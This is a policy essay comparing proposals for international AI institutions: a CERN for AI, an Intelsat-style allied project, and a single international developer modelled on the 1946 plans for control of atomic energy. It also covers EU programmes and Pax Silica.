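*A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026) makes the case from the point of view of academics. Koukoulopoulos, a mathematician in Montreal, wrote it shortly after OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. OpenAI used an internal model much more capable than anything it offered to the public. If this continues, the few scientists whom AI companies employ or choose to work with will have tools that nobody else can get at any price. Young researchers are especially vulnerable. Julia Stadlmann spent two years improving a record about gaps between prime numbers that had stood for more than a decade, and AI-assisted work beat her result within days.

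Scientists also need to know that a company's systems will not reuse the unpublished ideas and partial results they type into its model. Koukoulopoulos cites the dispute over how OpenAI reached its Navier–Stokes result as an example of how even the possibility of reuse damages trust. The remedy would be a publicly funded AI system that every researcher could use for free, with more compute for projects that apply for it.

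A public data centre shared by scientists would resemble CERN, where physicists share machines that no university could buy. But an accelerator produces the collisions that physicists study, while a data centre would be useful to these scientists only if somebody supplied a leading model to run on it. The public laboratory would have to train one, which is very expensive, or license one from the companies whose power it should offset.

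Safety research fits the CERN model better in this respect. Ho and colleagues suggest an AI Safety Project, which would bring leading researchers and engineers together to make advanced AI safe, at a scale that separate university groups cannot reach. A better way to test a model helps every developer and everyone who uses AI, so a company that pays for the research gets only part of the benefit and will tend to do too little. Chatham House's examples of such research are benchmarks for model reliability, tools for auditing models and datasets that reveal harmful bias. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, puts the AI industry's spending on safety at about 2% of its research budget. That figure must depend on what counts as safety, but few people would argue that companies do enough.

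An international laboratory might also be more credible than a company that tests its own models, because it would have no product to sell. It could compare models from competing companies, and governments with very different interests might accept its findings more readily than those of an American or a Chinese institute. Most of the results would be more useful the more widely they spread, so CERN's rule that results be made public would usually help.

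The most detailed plan, from the Centre for Future Generations, is more ambitious. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) describe an institution that would do basic research on understanding AI models and making them reliable, scale up the best ideas into advanced models, develop applications and work on hardware. They argue that Europe depends on foreign AI that its hospitals and manufacturers do not fully trust, which slows adoption. A laboratory specialising in trustworthy AI could serve those users and give Europe some influence over how the technology develops.

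Their design departs from CERN's way of organising research. Half of it follows ARPA, the American defence research agency that paid for ARPANET, and would give programme directors great freedom to choose and fund teams in universities and companies. The other half is a set of in-house teams, because work on powerful models needs tight security and people who can exchange ideas quickly. In an earlier report, Pataki, Reddel and colleagues recommended one central hub for the researchers, as at CERN, but with the compute in up to five other places instead of on the same site. This is reasonable, since a researcher can use a data centre from anywhere.

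A board of member countries would have final control. Two panels of independent experts would advise it, one on whether the work still served the mission and the other on decisions to scale up or release a model. The first members would be EU and European Economic Area countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later in lower tiers, with less access to sensitive technology.

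The laboratory would be a Joint Undertaking, a legal form that the EU already uses for research partnerships with industry. This would avoid the years that a new treaty could take, but it would give up part of what CAIRNE values in CERN, because the laboratory would be an EU body with companies among its funders.

Petropoulos and colleagues put the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, or at least €10 billion a year, roughly eight times what CERN's members pay annually. The money would come from the EU, member countries, private partners, licences and renting out compute. The sum is huge for a research institute but not for an AI developer. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. Petropoulos and colleagues reply that money does not decide everything, and cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that produced a strong model with relatively few resources.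 *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that a new European developer would stay two or three generations behind the leaders. If that is right, the laboratory could still do useful research on reliability, but it would have trouble giving Europe the independence its supporters want.

### What the European Union has done

The European Commission adopted the phrase "CERN for AI" early. In July 2024 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed a European AI Research Council to pool resources as CERN does (Centre for Future Generations, *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*). A few months before, the Commission's scientific advisers had recommended a "CERN for AI" to give researchers more computing power and data. Critics quoted in Science|Business' *EU science advisers back call for a 'CERN for AI'* (2024) thought the proposal too narrow and too dispersed, and noted that it lacked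 a definite budget. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen took credit for launching the idea.

Two programmes followed. One is a set of very large data centres, which the Commission calls AI gigafactories. The EU invited bids to build them in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Koukoulopoulos reports that the EU will support up to seven, with as much as €10 billion of public money, and expects this to bring in at least €20 billion more.

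The other programme, RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), is meant to give scientists better access to AI. In October 2026 the Commission added a scheme through which companies and foundations pledge models, computing time, software, data or training. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind among the first to take part. Participants must show support for science beyond their direct commercial interests. Scientists who use a model through this scheme will still depend on a company's goodwill, which Koukoulopoulos wants to avoid.

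Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of "playing with words". They describe the gigafactories as a series of supercomputers across Europe and the science programme as largely a bundle of calls for grant applications over the next few years. Neither has its own treaty, a council of member states or a central laboratory where researchers work together. Hoos and Irgens want a coalition of EU members and like-minded countries to found such a laboratory. The Centre for Future Generations, which is friendlier to the Commission, similarly warned in *The RAISE trilemma* that without focus the science programme might become "everything and nothing at once". It proposed an independent institution with a central research hub and a network of programmes around it.

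Hoos and Irgens are right that these programmes are not much like CERN. They would still be useful, because European researchers and start-ups lack compute and gigafactories would provide some sooner than a new treaty organisation could. The CERN label, however, lets the Commission present the problem as solved when nobody has created the shared laboratory.

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland moved closer to a shared public laboratory on 2 December 2026, when they launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The initiative will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory (Élysée press release, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). The laboratory will be non-profit, and private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle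 : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it will work on frontier AI models to reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers, with more than €1 billion of initial funding, and should open in the second quarter of 2027.

EFAI has the coalition of states that Hoos and Irgens asked for, and a laboratory instead of a chain of data centres. But private partners are paying for much of it, whereas CAIRNE thinks public funding protects CERN's decisions from private interests. Its five-year commitment is also short compared with CERN's seventy years. EFAI's initial funding is about a thirtieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues thought a European laboratory would need in its first three years. With that budget, EFAI might make real progress on a few well-chosen problems, but it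 is unlikely to train models that match the best American ones unless it finds a much cheaper method or much more money.

### Objections

Chatham House set out the main difficulties with an international laboratory for AI safety, several of which arise because the laboratory would be separate from the companies. Researchers in Geneva would see less of the work inside developers in California, and might miss dangers that researchers there would notice. The best safety research may also need daily contact with the newest models and the people who train them. Ho and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own proposal, and say it may not be worth drawing safety researchers away from the leading developers.

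Supporters answer that many good researchers do not want to work for a technology company and currently have few alternatives. Hoos has described a CERN for AI as a "beacon" that would attract talent from around the world. How much the objection matters depends on where the staff come from. Hiring fifty people from the safety teams of leading companies may weaken those teams at a critical time, whereas training doctoral students and attracting scientists from other fields would increase the total number of safety researchers. CERN's practice of sending people home after a few years might also help, provided companies would take them back and let them publish.

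Another objection is that experiments cannot settle some of the questions that matter most. Physicists at CERN could find out whether the Higgs boson existed, but measuring how often an AI model gives dangerous advice won't show how much danger is acceptable or who should bear it. Tests on the model alone will also miss harms that appear only when someone puts it to a particular use, such as deciding who gets a loan. Chatham House worries that a prestigious technical institute could distract governments from regulation and public debate. One possible remedy it mentions is to let a representative sample of the public help decide what the laboratory should count as safe.

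This is a good reason to keep the laboratory's job narrow. Regulators already rely on scientists to measure risks in food and medicine without letting them decide what the law should allow. A CERN for AI could do the same job, and Chatham House agrees that it would add to regulation, not replace it. The objection is more serious for proposals in which the laboratory would also build and release advanced models, because its staff would then make those decisions themselves.

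The hardest problem is access to models. A laboratory that concentrates on safety will probably not own the most capable models, so it will need companies to let it study theirs. Companies have reasons to refuse, because their training data and designs are valuable secrets and some tests may require a copy of the model, which someone could steal. Even a company that publishes its findings will do so after a delay.

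Chatham House offers several partial answers. An intergovernmental body might be well placed to negotiate access to many companies' models. Governments could also require companies to share safety information, as they do in aerospace. And some research, such as work on how models function internally, may not need the latest models. A legal duty to share information looks the most dependable of these, because a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient. But a government can impose such a duty only on companies that are based in its territory or want to do business there. Without the United States, a laboratory would therefore be less able to get information from most of the companies it needed to study.

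Companies could also gain too much influence over the laboratory. Chatham House thinks a council like CERN's would help, since no single member could control it and corporate lobbyists would have to persuade many governments. That protection would be weaker if companies provided money, models or chips, as they do in the European programmes.

In October 2026 CERN signed a statement of intent with the French AI company Mistral to build what Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026) describes as a "Large Physics Model". This would be a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can do many different tasks. It would learn from billions of simulated particle collisions and replace some of the specialised programs that CERN now uses to identify particles. *CERN unveils plans for AI foundation model to tackle particle physics* (Duncombe,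 2026) reports that the model is called FLARE and should match GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, in complexity. The first version will study jets, the narrow sprays of particles that collisions produce, and a later one may cover whole collisions. Maurizio Pierini, who leads CERN's work on AI, calls FLARE "high-risk, high-gain" and admits that it may not work.

CERN chose Mistral partly because it likes to return technological work to its member states, and Pierini says no other European company is at the same level. So the partnership doesn't prove that CERN needed a company's help. Still, one of the world's best-equipped public laboratories wanted that help to build a model on the scale of one from 2020. CERN could also offer about a million terabytes of data from its collider in return. A new public AI laboratory would have no such data to offer when it began negotiating with companies.

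## The case for an allied venture led by one country, like Intelsat

When Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing in May 1961, he also announced plans for a worldwide system of communications satellites. NASA went to the Moon alone, but the United States built the satellite system with its allies, through Intelsat. People who want the United States to develop advanced AI with its allies take Intelsat as their model.

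### Why the United States shared its satellites

The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957, but the United States launched the first communications satellite a year later and stayed ahead in that field. According to Forethought, American officials therefore saw a global network as a quick win in the space race. They also wanted to be the first to bring satellite communications to developing countries, where they hoped to spread American culture and keep governments from turning communist.

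Without government action, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built the first international satellite network. It handled almost all international calls from the United States, and in 1960 it told the telecommunications regulator that it planned a satellite system. AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky as seen from the ground, so the system would have needed many satellites and expensive ground stations. AT&T also had little commercial reason to serve poor countries, since most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe.

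The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the Earth and work with simpler ground stations. These satellites suited developing countries, and the armed forces liked them because troops abroad could use portable stations. Medium-altitude technology was further along, so the government chose a system that suited its foreign policy over the one it could probably have had soonest.

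Officials disagreed about who should own the system. The Defense Department wanted a private owner, which it thought would be faster, while the State and Justice Departments wanted a public one. The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 was a compromise that created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with a mandate to set up a global system with other countries. Telecommunications companies and the general public each got half the shares and six seats on the board, and the US president filled the other three seats. Opponents in the Senate had filibustered the bill for several weeks. A State Department official recalled in an interview for the COMSAT History Project that they stopped only when the administration agreed to further hearings on foreign policy.

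The United States made this commitment without consulting its future partners, who had put no serious pressure on it to share. It did not need their money, since COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares, and investors wanted more than it had to sell. But the United States did need other countries to build ground stations or allow Americans to build them, and to agree on which radio frequencies to reserve for space. It also wanted a propaganda victory, and imposing a system on the world would have reflected poorly on American leadership. Anyone who cites Intelsat as a model for AI therefore has to explain what sharing AI would give the United States that it could not get alone.

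### How Intelsat worked

Within a month of the act, the American government had decided to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the negotiations. It feared that the Soviet Union would delay talks at the UN and that poorer countries would insist on one vote per country. It negotiated mainly with Western Europe and demanded that Canada, Japan and Australia take part as a counterweight. The Europeans considered threatening to set up a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The interim agreements opened for signature in August 1964, two years after the act, with 19 founding participants.

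Each member's quota set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. COMSAT managed the system under the direction of a committee of members and bought the satellites from other companies. Under the treaty text published by the UK Foreign Office, the committee had to approve any contract worth more than $500,000. Users, including the members themselves, paid for the capacity they used, at rates meant to cover running costs and repay the members' investment with a return.

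The committee and COMSAT had to buy the best equipment at the best price. They had to spread the work among members in proportion to their quotas only when bids were comparable. This requirement was much weaker than fair return, the rule that a member's industry receives contracts in proportion to what the member pays. American companies, which had the most experience, could therefore win most of the work if their bids were better.

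Members could also use inventions made under Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for the Intelsat system. The rule did not cover rocket technology, which the United States kept to itself because a rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a nuclear warhead.

### The voting rules in numbers

The United States began with 61 of the 100 votes. Under the treaty, countries that joined later could hold at most 17% of the votes between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion to make room. The United States would therefore always keep at least 83% of its original share, or 50.6% of the votes.

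The treaty lists the starting share as 61.0%. Forethought's figure of 60.1% must be a mistake, because it would produce a minimum of 49.9%, but Forethought reports a minimum of 50.5% and a guaranteed American veto.

| | Votes at the start (%) | Votes once newcomers hold 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Japan and Australia | 8.5 | 7.1 |
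| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone as long as enough other members attended. But on fourteen matters, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, the United States needed another 12.5 votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 between them, so at least four had to come from Europe, and the Europeans could block a decision by voting together against it.

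The treaty also limited how long Europe could block a decision. For some decisions about the first satellites, the requirement fell from 12.5 extra votes to 8.5 if the committee had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5. Europe's power to block also depended on how many countries joined later, because newcomers with 17% of the votes could supply the 12.5 by themselves.

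In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The voting rules probably still influenced those decisions, because every member could work out who would win a vote if the talks failed.

### Success and decline

Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965. The treaty's goal was basic global coverage by late 1967, but Intelsat achieved it only in 1969, in time to broadcast the first Moon landing. Even with that delay, the system covered every inhabited continent eight years after Kennedy announced it.

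The 1964 agreements were temporary. The Europeans expected their technology to improve and wanted to renegotiate from a stronger position. The United States accepted temporary terms because it cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite, and was willing to give up influence later in return for control at the start.

Negotiations on permanent agreements began in 1969. *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969) records an objection by Kuwait's delegates that tying votes to investment would let fewer than ten countries control more than two-thirds of the shares. The permanent agreements took effect in February 1973, three years later than the founders had planned. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system, and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. They also added an assembly in which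 each country had one vote and made it easier for members to set up regional systems.

Intelsat then lost its near-monopoly, first to domestic satellites, then to regional systems and undersea fibre-optic cables. Competition in rich countries forced it to cut prices there, and its rules against price discrimination required it to offer poor countries the lower prices too. Rich members no longer saw much reason to support it, and after the Cold War ended, the United States had less interest in winning over developing countries. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

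### Proposals for AI

Forethought uses this history to argue that an "Intelsat for AGI" is worth considering. Any international project would need American support, and weighted voting could offer the United States primary control while giving allies meaningful influence. A few close allies could sign an interim agreement quickly and settle the harder questions later. These founders might have full access to the technology, while countries that joined later would have less. Forethought also thinks the founders could influence what kind of AI gets built, much as the United States used Intelsat to get geostationary satellites. The founders could fund safe and useful applications and prohibit dangerous ones.

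Forethought does not claim that governments should centralise AGI development. It also leaves the voting formula open, which could be one of the hardest parts to negotiate. Intelsat estimated each country's use from international telephone traffic, but also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico therefore raised the American share. A formula for AI based on ownership of compute would favour the United States, while one based on the number of users might eventually favour India.

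In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024), a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a public-private partnership in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together at highly secure facilities. Belfield writes that by 2030 a single training run might use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, released in 2023, and might need five gigawatts of electricity and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Only the richest companies and states could afford this, so the alternatives to a joint project would be megaprojects run by technology giants or by single countries. Belfield argues that an allied project could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than either.

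The partnership would begin with a pilot project and expand if the pilot went well. It would then absorb the remaining frontier projects and, finally, seek agreements with adversaries. By that stage it would be close to a single developer, like the AGI project in Forethought's general design.

Belfield wants the partnership to be part of a wider system of control. An international agency would check how countries supervise large training runs, and only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks this is practical because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, while the dual-use nuclear goods that governments already control each have six to 59 manufacturers. The plan depends on compute remaining the main source of progress in AI. Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced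 the need for compute or if developers could spread training across many smaller data centres.

### What allies would bring and gain

The United States needs its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. In the 1960s it could have built the satellites without foreign technology, but it now relies on TSMC in Taiwan, which makes most of the leading AI chips, and on ASML in the Netherlands, which makes machines TSMC needs. Forethought calls both currently irreplaceable. Allied countries also have many good AI researchers, some of whom might be more willing to join an international project than an American one. Allied participation could also make American AI more acceptable to other governments.

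Allies could help pay too, although the sums would be much larger than for Intelsat. Britain's quota of 8.4% came to about $17 million of the $200 million the founders expected to spend. The same share of a $100 billion AI project would be $8.4 billion.

In return, allies would get access to the best models and a say in how the project developed and released them. Few allies could build such models themselves. Forethought expects the benefits of AGI to be so large that even a small share would be worth having, which should make agreement easier. But the 1964 Intelsat negotiations were quick partly because the Europeans had little to bargain with. The Netherlands has a much stronger position today and could demand far more than the 1% of the votes it received then.

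### Where the comparison weakens

Communications satellites had military uses but could not have decided a war by themselves. Armed forces also set up separate satellite systems for secret communications, so Intelsat could stay mostly commercial. Even so, American arms export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military systems. Advanced AI could help with intelligence, cyberattacks, drones and weapons research, so the United States would have much stronger reasons to keep it secret.

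Forethought replies that a project with fewer members would still be feasible. It suggests the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. Other countries could join with limited access. Forethought also hopes that AI might make it easier to check that nobody uses the project's models for military purposes.

A Five Eyes project would be easier to keep secret, but it would leave out Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Two of these are home to the companies Forethought cites to show how much the United States depends on its allies. Limited access might not be enough to persuade them to cooperate. Intelsat's partners accepted American control of the rockets because they could own and use the satellites without controlling the rockets. The commercial and dangerous parts of a general-purpose model are much harder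 to separate, because the same model might help design both a drug and a weapon. The project could let members use a model without giving them a copy, but then they would be closer to customers than to owners.

Governments also had more control over satellite technology in the 1960s than they have over AI today. NASA and the Defense Department had developed much of it, and the American government controlled every rocket that could launch an American satellite. AT&T could not have built its network without government help. By contrast, the leading AI companies already have their own models, and private owners hold most of the chips. Forethought expects governments to become more involved because of AI's cost, military importance and dangers, and the risk of monopoly. It accepts that nobody knows when this will happen or whether it will be enough.

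Intelsat also left out the main rival, the Soviet Union, but this did little harm because the Soviets had weaker satellite technology and mostly needed long-distance links within their own territory. China has some of the world's leading AI companies, so an allied project that excluded it might speed up the race, and each side would have reason to fear what the other was building. Forethought recognises that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war, but thinks a small group of allies would be much easier to organise. As a compromise, it proposes starting with allies and offering wider, more limited membership later. That could work if China were willing to wait for an offer on worse terms, but it has little reason to wait while it can build advanced AI itself.

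The interim agreement may be the hardest part of Intelsat to copy. The Europeans accepted a weak position in 1964 because they expected a stronger one later. If an AI project built AGI during its interim period, the United States might no longer need its partners when the time came to renegotiate. Forethought asks whether anyone could enforce the agreement if one member gained a decisive advantage, but does not answer. Intelsat members could leave with three months' notice. If the United States left an AI project on similar terms, it might keep the data centres and the models, leaving its partners with a claim for compensation. Allies could insist on hosting some of the data centres and keeping copies of the models, but each extra copy would also have to be protected from theft.

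### Pax Silica and the existing alliances

The United States has begun to organise its allies around AI through Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things that AI needs. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed its founding declaration in December 2025. The declaration encourages partnerships on many technologies, including "frontier foundation models", but creates no joint organisation, budget or voting system (Australian Department of Industry, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). Singapore's digital ministry described it as non-binding (MDDI, 2025).

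Pax Silica grew quickly in 2026. In June the European Commission signed on behalf of the EU, and 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), they committed to policies that favour growth over strict regulation. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan. They include the main places that make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so the United States has already gathered many of the partners an allied AI project would need. Bean defends the initiative but notes that critics call it unfocused and too centred on the United States. They also object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. The United States had insisted on including Canada in Intelsat in 1964.

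On 15 November 2026, the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration. The ten countries agreed on a common framework for identifying the technologies and infrastructure they need to protect, and called for stronger enforcement of their national rules against theft and hostile control. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they also proposed five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains, security and the adoption of AI. The declaration could help the countries coordinate their policies, but it does not set up a joint project.

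Some Pax Silica plans involve building things. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and says it is unclear how the members will pay for them. Another plan is for a technology hub in the Philippines about the size of 3,000 football fields. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people have protested against the hub. These projects could strengthen the supply chain, but none would have the members own or train an advanced AI model together.

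The United States may also ask its partners to give up alternatives. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026), a Reuters report from August 2026, describes a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 countries that had signed the June statement. In the draft, the department warned that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives". An American official said this meant that countries could not also join China's new AI cooperation organisation. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both. Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether it might change it first.

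Intelsat's founders also agreed to support a single system, but in return they received shares, votes and a promise of later negotiations. Pax Silica offers its members access to investment opportunities and closer ties with the United States, but no formal vote on American decisions. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer calls it "good" and "overdue" but doubts that the United States should force countries to choose. Many governments already worry about depending too much on the United States, and Bremmer warns that President Trump's policies may not last. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the San Francisco group "an exclusive small circle".

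Partners have also said that they want more influence. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asks for a part in setting common standards for controlling AI "rather than having something that gets imposed". An EU representative says in the same article that the bloc will discuss frontier models and chips with the United States but will not negotiate over its own laws. Finland, Germany and the Netherlands belong to Pax Silica but also helped launch EFAI, the new European laboratory, so they are at least trying to build the alternative that Europe lacked in 1964. An American offer of a real vote would have to be good enough to make them prefer a joint project to their own.

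## The case for a single international developer

An allied project would still have competitors, China above all, and would be under pressure to stay ahead of them. Some people therefore want states to create a joint body with the sole right to build AI above a set level of capability. Companies, armed forces and national laboratories would have to stop at that level. The closest precedent is the international authority for nuclear energy that the United States proposed in 1946, which was never created.

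### Why the 1946 planners distrusted inspection

In January 1946, five months after the atomic bombs fell on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, how the world might control nuclear energy. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants, including Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The result is usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

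Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) began with the most popular idea of the time, which was that countries would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check. After seven weeks, they unanimously rejected it in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. Making fuel for power stations involves most of the same steps as making bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what a country intended. The report cites an estimate that a single uranium plant would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists worked. Few good scientists would want such a job, and inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind the people they were watching. They could not look for a factory that used a method they had never heard of. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a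 reason to cheat first.

Their alternative was an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own and run everything dangerous: uranium and thorium mines, refineries, the plants that made explosive material, and all research on atomic explosives. This would make violations much easier to recognise. If only the authority could lawfully mine uranium, then anybody else's mine would be a "red light", whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. The authority's scientists would also work at the front of the field, so they would know what a secret programme might look like.

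Countries and companies could still do safer work under licence, such as using radioactive materials in medicine or running power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the authority would treat to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants expected this to open about half of all atomic power to competition. But Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that denaturing does not work. The consultants had therefore drawn the line between safe and dangerous work in the wrong place, although they expected the authority to keep redrawing it.

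The scheme also depended on the lucky physical fact that nobody could make a bomb without uranium. The consultants wrote that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

Under the report's plan, the authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries, because it could not defend a plant against its host country. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones within reach. The United States would give up its plants, materials and knowledge in stages, but the report left open when the country would stop making bombs.

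### Baruch's changes and the Soviet answer

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had avoided the subject of punishment so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. But Baruch made punishment central to the plan. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said that no great power should be able to veto it.

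Zaidi and Dafoe describe two further changes. Private industry would keep more of the mining and refining, and the process would begin with a survey of uranium deposits. The survey would have made the Soviet Union reveal secrets while the United States had given up very little, so the Americans could have stopped partway and lost almost nothing.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, and only then discuss how to check compliance. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Each government was asking the other to give up its main advantage first, which was the bomb for the United States and secrecy for the Soviet Union.

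The veto got much of the attention. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates who applauded Baruch's speech privately called the part about the veto unrealistic. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless, because the only real way to punish a great power would have been to threaten war. A treaty on AI would have the same weakness.

Better terms might not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that the Soviet position moved a little. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any checks. But Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. According to Zaidi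 and Dafoe, the Americans were themselves negotiating only for propaganda by the middle of 1946.

The commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, received much weaker powers than the plan had proposed.

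Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed, so it is poor evidence about whether the authority would have worked once running. The episode does show that a radical idea can gain government support after a shock. Within a year of Hiroshima, the only country with atomic bombs had made it official policy to give them up on certain conditions.

### Sharing secrets with friends

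The United States found it hard to share nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had begun work on a bomb first. In 1943 Churchill asked Roosevelt for a free exchange of information. According to the Nuclear Museum, Roosevelt agreed to collaborate despite resistance from his scientific advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant. The two leaders signed an agreement in Quebec that August. Its preamble, in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), states that pooling "brains and resources" would be faster and that building the same large plants twice would waste money. People now give the same reasons for joint AI projects. The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass on information about it unless both agreed.

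In November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada initialled a memorandum promising "full and effective cooperation", but their governments soon quarrelled about what the phrase meant. Canadian diplomats said the British prime minister had urged Canada to take a strong position on the issue, according to the May 1946 *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*. A State Department paper on the dispute describes the cooperation as "neither full nor effective".

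Senator Brien McMahon's bill to put the American nuclear programme under civilian control at first left room for some exchange of scientific information with other countries. Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that this had changed by the time Congress passed the bill and Truman signed it in August 1946. The McMahon Act barred the sharing of "restricted data", civilian as well as military, and made no exception for Britain. Only two months earlier, Baruch had offered to share American nuclear knowledge with a world authority. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

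The British contributed scientists during the war and afterwards had only a leader's promise to rely on. Partners in an AI project would need a treaty approved by national legislatures, and preferably some of the computers and models on their own territory. Even then, a government that will not share its secrets with a close ally is unlikely to let an international staff produce them.

### Four designs for AI

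Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the purest version of a single international developer. One highly secure facility would be the only place in the world where it would be legal to train a model with more than a set amount of compute. They suggest a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs in training. Companies could still make narrow AI, such as systems that read medical scans. The consortium would start with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that were provably safe. It would move on to more powerful models only if it succeeded.

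Brundage would start with cooperation instead of a ban. Companies and countries would first develop secure chips and data centres together, then pool their safety research, then build AI well beyond human level, and finally spread the benefits. They could commit gradually. For example, one company might offer 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then offer 3%. They could also make promises that took effect only when enough others had joined. This answers the 1946 dispute better than either side did, since nobody has to give up a large advantage first. The plan works only if participants can check each other's contributions.

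Belfield, who proposed an allied partnership that would eventually absorb other frontier projects, has also sketched a stricter arrangement, which the Future of Life Institute summarises. An international agency would still check how countries use compute, but a single facility would do all frontier training and distribute the resulting models under the agency's supervision. The developer would then have a separate agency overseeing it, whereas the atomic authority proposed in 1946 would have been supervised only by the UN.

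Forethought's design has nine founders: the Five Eyes countries, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. It leaves out Taiwan so that China could join more easily later. The founders would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI. Members would need the project's permission for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, and they could not use such runs to create AI that automates AI research.

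| Proposal | Members | Control | Enforcement | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
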